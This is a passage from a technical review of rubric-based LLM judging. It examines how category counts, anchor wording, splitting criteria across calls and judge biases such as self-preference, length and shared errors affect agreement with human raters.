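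The translation research supports error marking more clearly than it supports computing the score from the marks. In Kocmi and colleagues' study, annotators who rated the passage after marking its errors gave slightly better scores than the formula computed from error marks. Fernandes and colleagues found the opposite for a large LLM, but their judge dates from 2023 and gave its direct ratings without marking errors first, so the marking, rather than the formula, might have produced the gain. Yandex's combined system ranked translations as well as an expert when it used its Accuracy and Fluency ratings, but not when it used its computed scores. This result only weakly favours direct rating, because the expert judgments used for comparison also differed between the two cases.

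A fairer test would have a current LLM mark the errors and then rate the same translation. Both the rating and the formula's result would be compared with the same human scores. The rating adds only a few characters of output, and it is useful even before anyone knows which score is better. If the judge gives a low rating but has marked no serious error, it may have left something out, and a person can check that passage first.

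## Which categories and anchors produce agreement

Two translation annotators can highlight the same error and still disagree on whether it is major or minor. An LLM judge can also find the right quotation but match it to the wrong anchor. LLM judges agree with people more often when there are fewer categories, partly because agreement by chance is more likely. Agreement also depends on which quality the judges are assessing and whether the anchors cover borderline cases.

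### Two categories or three

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated AI agents that search the web and write long reports. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks. Nine experts and three LLM judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then marked each report's criteria as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. The judges' macro F1 against the experts was 0.53 to 0.57. Counting "partly satisfied" as "not satisfied" raised macro F1 to between 0.72 and 0.76.

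The judges gave the same verdicts in both cases, so they had not become any better at reading the reports. Merging two categories removes every disagreement about which of the two applies. Suppose an expert and a judge classify 100 criteria as follows.

| Expert's verdict | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partly satisfied | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 50 | 7 | 3 |
| Partly satisfied | 7 | 4 | 4 |
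| Not satisfied | 5 | 5 | 15 |

They agree on 69 criteria, and macro F1 is 0.57. Merging "partly" and "not" turns the nine disagreements between those two categories into agreements, which raises the total to 78 and macro F1 to 0.77. F1 for "satisfied" stays at 0.82, so the whole improvement comes from combining two categories that were hard to tell apart.

Guessing also does better with fewer categories. A judge that guesses at random, but uses each category as often as people do, has an expected macro F1 of about 1/*k* with *k* categories. That is 0.50 with two and 0.33 with three. The following formula rescales macro F1 so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

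$$\frac{F_1 - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

On this scale, Sharma and colleagues' results average 0.46 with two categories and 0.32 with three. The gap shrinks from 0.19 to 0.14.

The wording of the middle category may explain some of the rest. The judges used one general description of "partly satisfied" for all 2,593 criteria. It covered anything incomplete, shallow or missing important parts, so it fit both a report that missed one detail and a report that got only one detail right. An anchor written for a single criterion, such as "names an action but not how to take it", is much narrower, so this experiment is weak evidence against three-level anchors of that kind.

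Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell systems apart. The three agents they tested ranked in the same order without it, but three agents are too few to show much. Removing partial credit lowered the agents' scores by 6 to 8 percentage points, from 67.7% to 61.5% for the best agent. In the parcel example, a reply that offers a refund without explaining how to claim it would then get zero, the same as a reply that offers nothing. If the shop improved its chatbot from offering nothing to offering a refund without instructions, the score would not change.

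An evaluator can record partial success without a middle category by asking two yes-or-no questions: whether the reply names an action, and whether it explains how to take it. The total still has three levels, but this requires an extra verdict.

### Skipped levels

CHARM-100, a dataset by Rao and Callison-Burch, contains 100 chatbot conversations with reference labels on six criteria. A language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, so a judge's agreement with the labels is only indirect evidence of how well it would agree with people. Gemini 3 Flash matched the label on 87% of conversations for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion. On four criteria, each with four ordered levels, it matched 38% to 58% of labels exactly but came within one level on 85% to 93%.

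With only four levels, it is easy to come within one level of the label, so the table compares the judge with a rule that always chooses the same middle level. The last column shows how often the judge matches the label when the two lower levels are merged into one category and the two upper levels into another. The rule's column and the last column are calculated from Rao and Callison-Burch's counts.

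| Criterion | Exact match | Within one level | Within one level, constant choice | Exact match, two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 58% | 93% | 91% | 86% |
| Satisfaction | 42% | 85% | 81% | 76% |
| Specificity | 40% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| Helpfulness | 38% | 85% | 81% | 78% |

The judge was barely better than the constant choice at coming within one level. It was much better at ordering the replies, which a constant choice cannot do, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.79.

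Rao and Callison-Burch warn that their results do not show yes-or-no criteria to be more reliable in general. Factual accuracy was the only such criterion, so its subject matter could explain the 87%. Merging the levels of the other four criteria partly avoids this problem, because it changes only the number of categories. With two categories, their kappas are 0.46 to 0.67, much closer than before to the 0.64 for factual accuracy. The number of levels therefore explains much of the original gap, although a judge that had only two options from the start might have answered differently.

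When the judge made errors, it usually rated replies too high, and it rarely used some of the middle levels. Of the 28 replies labelled "somewhat satisfied", it put 27 at "very satisfied" and none at the right level. It also rated all 21 "moderately specific" replies "very specific". These labels differ only in degree, so the judge has no feature to look for in the text that separates one from the next. A longer scale, such as the 0–5 range that did best in Li and colleagues' tests, helps only if the judge uses the levels in between.

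### Qualities that are hard to observe

Some qualities are hard to classify on any scale. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people rated 300 replies from 25 language models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same replies as part of a larger set. All raters marked how much they agreed with five statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The correlation between people and judges on individual replies ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

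The table gives ICCs. The first two columns use different forms of the statistic, so the figures are best compared within a column.

| Quality | What the statement asked | Among people | Among LLM judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | Did the AI hold back from engaging? | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Verbosity | Did it give more information than the user asked for? | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
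| Responsiveness | Did it respond to the user's specific situation? | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Boldness | Did it take an original approach? | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Deference | Did it defer to the user instead of offering its own judgment? | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

Contreras describes guardedness and verbosity as more directly observable, which would explain why people agreed on them most. The judges' agreement with people follows a similar order. Contreras calls this a "concreteness gradient" but doesn't claim that concreteness causes it. Responsiveness fits the pattern poorly, because people agreed on it least but the judges still matched them fairly well.

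Disagreement among people explains only part of the LLM judges' low correlation with human ratings of deference. If the reliability of the average human ratings was 0.20, even an error-free judge would correlate with them at only about 0.45 (√0.20), but the LLM judges reached only 0.14. For guardedness, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.66, and the judges came close to it.

Deference is hard to rate. In one prompt, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts. If the AI recommends searing it and then explains how to boil it anyway, a rater can point to both passages and still not know whether the AI deferred. The scale also didn't describe the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree", and we can't tell from the study how much clearer levels would have helped.

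Agreement also varies by subject when every criterion has a yes-or-no answer. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash check research reports against 931 such criteria. The two judges disagreed on 21.5% of all verdicts and on 27.9% of those that called for critical analysis. They disagreed on 36.7% of the 30 verdicts about numerical thresholds, which ought to be among the easiest criteria to check. With so few verdicts, this is weak evidence against the idea that concrete criteria are easier.

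### Cases that no anchor settles

Even when judges and people agree on the evidence, two anchors can also fit it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 essay answers about company and partnership law. The official rules define eight tiers by whether the conclusion is right and how good the reasoning is. The grader chooses a tier and then a score within its range, in half-point steps. For example, a right conclusion with good reasoning gets 7 to 8 points, and one with unusable reasoning gets 0 to 1.

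The table shows Krippendorff's alpha among the examiners and among three of the judges: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Answers | Examiners | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Questions 1 and 3 (10 answers) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Question 2 (5 answers) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| All 15 answers | 0.36 | 0.77 |

The difference comes mainly from three answers to question 2. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The rules don't specify whether that omission makes the reasoning unusable. One examiner thought it did and gave 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave 6 to 8. The three LLM judges named the missing section in all nine of their justifications and gave 5.5 to 7 points. The rubric needed a rule for how much the omission matters. Better evidence extraction would not have resolved the dispute, because everyone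 had already noticed the omission.

The judges' high agreement with each other did not reveal the problem. On the disputed answers, 22 of the 26 judges scored close to the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. GPT-5.4 Nano came nearest, with scores of 1, 5.5 and 0.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing the judge that best matches the examiners' average tends to favor one that follows the majority. Here the majority was two examiners against one, and the exam board may still intend the strict reading. Someone with authority over the rubric has to decide which reading is correct. Han and Kim's experiment with rewritten rubrics showed that when a model clarifies the wording by itself, judges may agree more with each other without agreeing more with people.

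Choosing a number within a tier combines anchored classification with direct rating, and it keeps some of the problems of numerical ranges. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. The tiers' ranges also overlap, so a score of 5 can mean a right conclusion with either "some" or "acceptable" reasoning. Evaluators who use this format should store the tier as well as the number.

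### Rewriting a vague anchor

Suppose the shop also wants its chatbot's replies to show concern for the customer. The table gives two versions of the anchors.

| Points | Vague anchor | Observable anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shows little concern | Does not apologise |
| 5 | Shows some concern | Apologises, but mentions no detail of the customer's case |
| 10 | Shows real concern | Apologises and mentions a detail of the customer's case |

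Two readers can easily disagree on whether "Sorry about the delay" shows some concern or real concern. With the observable anchors, they look for an apology and a detail. They still need a rule for borderline cases, such as counting "five days" as a detail but not "the delay", because the chatbot could apologise for "the delay" to anyone whose parcel is late. Under that rule, "Sorry about the delay" gets 5 points.

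The new anchors still give 0 points to "Five days is far too long to wait" because it mentions a detail but doesn't apologise, although the supervisors may think it shows more concern than a stock apology. Listing the possible combinations of apology and detail before freezing the anchors exposes such cases. The judge could decide separately whether a reply apologises and whether it mentions a detail, and code could assign a value to each of the four combinations.

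Observable anchors can also narrow what the score measures. A chatbot could insert "five days" into a cold reply and earn full points. The evaluator should have people rate some replies for concern without seeing the anchors, then check whether the replies that match the top anchor also get the highest ratings.

### Descriptions and examples

Some experiments have tested whether descriptions of the score levels help by running a judge with and without them. Descriptions helped GPT-4o in Yamauchi and colleagues' tests, but in Kucia and colleagues' tests they hurt Llama-3.1-70B when it scored several criteria at once. Both judges are old models and both gave numbers, so these tests cannot show whether choosing an anchor works better than choosing a number, or whether observable anchors work better than vague ones. Research on human supervisors suggests only modest gains from anchors.

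Short examples inside a criterion seem to help slightly. Sharma and colleagues' experts included some in brackets, such as the names of relevant studies or policies. Removing them lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro F1 by 0.01 to 0.03 with two categories and by 0.03 to 0.04 with three.

When an LLM expanded each criterion to about 100 words, with more detail and examples, macro F1 with two categories fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Random guessing would score about 0.50. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting changed the meaning of the criteria. The LLM was instructed to add any missing information, but the experts had based their verdicts on the original wording, so a judge could fail a report for lacking a detail that no expert had asked for. An evaluator who uses an LLM to improve anchors should have a person approve every added requirement.

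Another option is to show the judge whole replies with their correct categories. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on CHARM-100 with three examples per criterion. Removing the examples lowered exact agreement by 0.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each setup ran only once, so these differences could be due to chance. Agreement varied far more between judges. With the examples, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the labels, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama-3.1-8B 19.4%.

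## Does splitting the task reduce bias?

Structured scoring can remove a bias only at the step where the bias enters. If code assigns the numbers, the judge can't favour some numbers over others, but it can still be too generous when it picks an anchor. The table shows where each bias could shrink or survive, and whether researchers have measured a reduction.

| Bias | How structured scoring could reduce it | Where it can still enter | Measured or only argued? |
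|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for certain numbers | Code assigns the numbers | The judge may overuse certain anchors | Follows from the design |
| Harshness or leniency | Anchors say what each level requires | The judge may read the anchors more strictly than people do | Only argued |
| Position | The judge reads one reply at a time | The order of criteria or anchors | Follows from the design for replies, only argued for the rest |
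| Length | Padding matches no anchor | Longer replies offer more to quote | Only argued |
| Self-preference | Narrow questions leave less room for taste | The choice of anchor | Measured: weaker than in side-by-side comparisons, but similar to direct rating |
| Halo effect | Separate calls hide the other verdicts | The judge still reads the whole text | Measured: separate calls roughly halved it |

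### Harshness and position

LLM judges can still be much too harsh when they choose anchors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, whose main tests date from September 2026, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of texts that people had already rated. On seven of the sets, the judges scored most criteria by choosing from ordered levels described in words. On six of those seven, all three judges chose lower levels on average than people did.

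The gap was largest on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English. People put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, but no judge put more than 4.2% there. The judges averaged 0.77 to 1.28 levels below the human labels. Rounding half-way human averages up accounts for only about 0.23 of a level of this gap. The anchors didn't remove the judges' harshness, though they may have reduced it. The judges didn't also rate these essays directly, so there is no baseline for comparison.

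*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding of position bias, in which the order of the criteria affects the scores when a judge assesses several of them in one call.

### Length

In the parcel example, a longer apology should not help a reply on the criterion about a usable next step, because it names no action. This is the argument for expecting less length bias. But a longer reply also gives the judge more sentences that it could mistake for evidence. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 2% of irrelevant sentences as naming an action. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false match in *n* irrelevant sentences is

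$$1 - 0.98^n$$

This is about 10% for five sentences and 33% for 20. The same effect would lower the scores of long replies on a criterion that penalises a fault.

Asking a judge for separate verdicts on several criteria does not prevent length bias. Mikhailov and colleagues had 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Each judge gave verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality in one call. Ten of the 12 favoured longer responses more often than human annotators did. The researchers did not measure length bias with one criterion per call, so splitting the criteria across calls might still reduce it.

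Long answers can get low marks under a detailed rubric. In *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) describe answers of more than 2,000 words that earned at most half marks for depth and for applying the law to the facts. They chose these answers partly for their low marks, so the finding doesn't rule out that length affected the other scores.

None of these studies measured length bias under both direct rating and structured scoring. The bias also varies by judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Gemini models and Llama favoured padded answers, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

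### Self-preference

A judge can favour its own work even when each criterion has a checkable answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge their own and each other's answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judge read a program and decided whether it would pass a given test. Running the program gave the correct verdict. The researchers looked only at tests that a program had failed, and calculated

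$$R = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A value above 1 indicates self-preference. The table also gives *R* for HealthBench, where the majority verdict of five LLM judges served as the correct answer.

| Judge | Own failures passed, LiveCodeBench | Others' failures passed, LiveCodeBench | *R*, LiveCodeBench | *R*, HealthBench |
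|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio partly reflects skill, because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. But on 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 passed its own program 5.45 times as often as Claude's. When judging, GPT-5 may also have repeated the misunderstanding that caused the bug in its program.

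Pombal and colleagues compared several ways of judging on IFEval, using only open-weight judges. Self-preference was about as strong when the judge gave a verdict on each criterion as when it gave a direct rating, and much stronger when it compared two answers side by side. Asking about one criterion per call produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them at once.

This is the most direct evidence on whether splitting the task reduces self-preference, and it gives little support to the idea that it does. However, for the direct rating, the judge read the same checklist and reported the fraction of criteria met, such as "2/3". A freely chosen rating from 1 to 10 without a checklist might leave more room for self-preference.

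Self-preference can be large enough to change a ranking. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the reference scores justified, after an adjustment for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about emergency referrals, but Pombal and colleagues found no clear difference between criteria on accuracy, completeness and following instructions. Writing more checkable criteria may therefore not be enough to remove the bias.

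### One criterion per call

Splitting the task has reduced the halo effect more clearly than any other bias. In Sunkavalli's test of six cheaper judges, the median correlation between criteria, after adjusting for essay quality, fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when each criterion had its own call. The correlation fell for five of the six judges. The test was exploratory, but *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges of text and images, had a similar result. Judges that assessed several criteria in one call were more likely to prefer the same response on all of them, even though the prompt told them to treat each criterion separately.

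Less halo does not necessarily mean more accurate verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* includes a direct test, in which the three judges assessed the same texts with one criterion per call and then with the whole rubric at once. Of 27 combinations of judge and dataset, 16 had nearly equal accuracy and 7 were inconclusive. The remaining four differed significantly:

| Judge | Dataset | Change in accuracy with the whole rubric |
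|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | ELLIPSE (learner essays) | +5.9 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | ELLIPSE | +6.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | LFQA (long answers to questions) | −5.3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | HelpSteer2 (chatbot replies) | −4.5 points |

Only the two gains on ELLIPSE clearly remained after correction for the number of comparisons. Luna's accuracy there was 14.1% with separate calls, so giving the judge the whole rubric helped most where it was very inaccurate.

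Separate calls changed individual verdicts, but the changes mostly cancelled out in the overall accuracy. Luna's verdicts differed between separate calls and whole-rubric requests on 24.3% of items, while repeating identical whole-rubric requests on a sample changed only 13.8%. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, although they required 4.9 times as many requests.

Mikhailov and colleagues found no benefit from separate calls either. Splitting the calls lowered average macro F1 by 0.2 points when judges gave only verdicts and by 3.0 points when they wrote a reason before each verdict. In the second case, every judge did worse. Zhang and colleagues describe one criterion per call, with a critique before the verdict, as a common setup for open-ended tasks. A judge that has to write about safety alone may look for a difference that people consider unimportant, and the annotators called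 94.6% of the safety comparisons ties.

Human halo could also explain why separate calls don't raise agreement. If the annotators let their general impression affect every criterion, a judge that scores each criterion separately will match them less well, even if its verdicts are more valid. Separate calls make more sense for an evaluator who needs to know which criteria a reply failed than for one who only needs a total.

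### Errors that judges share

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* mainly compares LLM judges with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. One decision model, Jev, was significantly less accurate than an LLM judge in only 4 of 27 comparisons, and even the cheapest LLM judge cost 29 times as much as Jev. The two kinds of model mostly made the same mistakes, even though they work so differently.

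The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets. With one criterion per call, the LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the share would have been about 50.3%, given how often each judge chose that answer on comparable items. With the whole rubric in one call, the share was 96.8%. The companies' more expensive models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 94.8% of verdicts. For the confident errors of a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the LLM judges' share was 86.5%.

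Some of these errors may be defensible. Of the 72 errors from datasets with several human raters per item, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges also all tended to choose low levels, possibly because the human raters followed conventions that the judges' rubric did not mention.

Shared errors survive voting for the same reason that bias survives averaging: every judge makes them. They can also survive splitting. If $b_c$ is the shared error on criterion *c*, and code applies weights $w_c$ that add up to 1, the final score is still wrong by

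$$\sum_c w_c b_c$$

Splitting the task shrinks this sum only if the judges are too generous on some criteria and too harsh on others.

In the parcel example, three judges might all think that "you can ask for a refund" explains how to get one. They would all choose the top anchor, so the majority verdict would be wrong too. A separate call for this criterion would not help, because the mistake comes from how the judges read the anchor. On Jev's confident errors, the median verdict of the three LLM judges matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of 84 items with separate calls, and on all 83 usable items with the whole rubric.

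Voting works better against a bias that only one judge has. In Pombal and colleagues' test on LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 when a five-judge panel that included GPT-5 decided by majority. The ratio stayed above 1 partly because the judges shared errors. On tests that every model's program had failed, the correct verdict was always "fail", so any agreement above chance had to come from shared mistakes. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.154 on those tests and 0.308 on a similar but much smaller set from IFEval.

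### Human-written and model-written answers

Even with a detailed rubric, a judge may assess human writing more accurately than LLM output. In BenGER, GPT-5.4-mini scored answers to German law exam questions on ten criteria, including whether the result was correct and how well the answer applied the law to the facts. The judge saw a reference solution but not who had written the answer. The task was split into criteria, but the judge rated each one directly with a number instead of classifying the answer against anchors.

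Nagl and colleagues checked the judge on 45 answers, 15 of them written by LLMs. The judge's scores for whether the result was correct had a correlation with human reviewers' scores of 0.76 on human-written answers and 0.62 on LLM-written ones. With so few LLM-written answers, a rough 95% interval for the second figure runs from 0.16 to 0.86, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also used the alt-test to see whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human reviewer, with the task creator's grade as the standard. On human-written answers, the judge matched or beat 60% of the reviewers, which passes the 50% threshold. On LLM-written answers, it beat none of them and failed the test.

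This result also comes from just five blind reviewers, so one reviewer changes the winning rate by 20 percentage points. Each reviewer had scored only 7 to 21 answers. The 95% interval for the primary judge's winning rate runs from 15% to 95%, and none of the six judges tested had a lower bound above 50%.

Self-preference is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because all six judges, including models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Qwen, did worse on LLM-written answers. A general bias toward LLM-style text could still affect all of them. Another possibility is that LLMs more often reach a result by a route that the reference solution doesn't cover. BenGER has no overall rating from the same judge for comparison, so it can't show whether the rubric made the difference smaller or larger. Evaluators scoring LLM output should still include LLM-written texts in the human-scored sample,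 because a judge's good agreement with human scores on human writing may not carry over.
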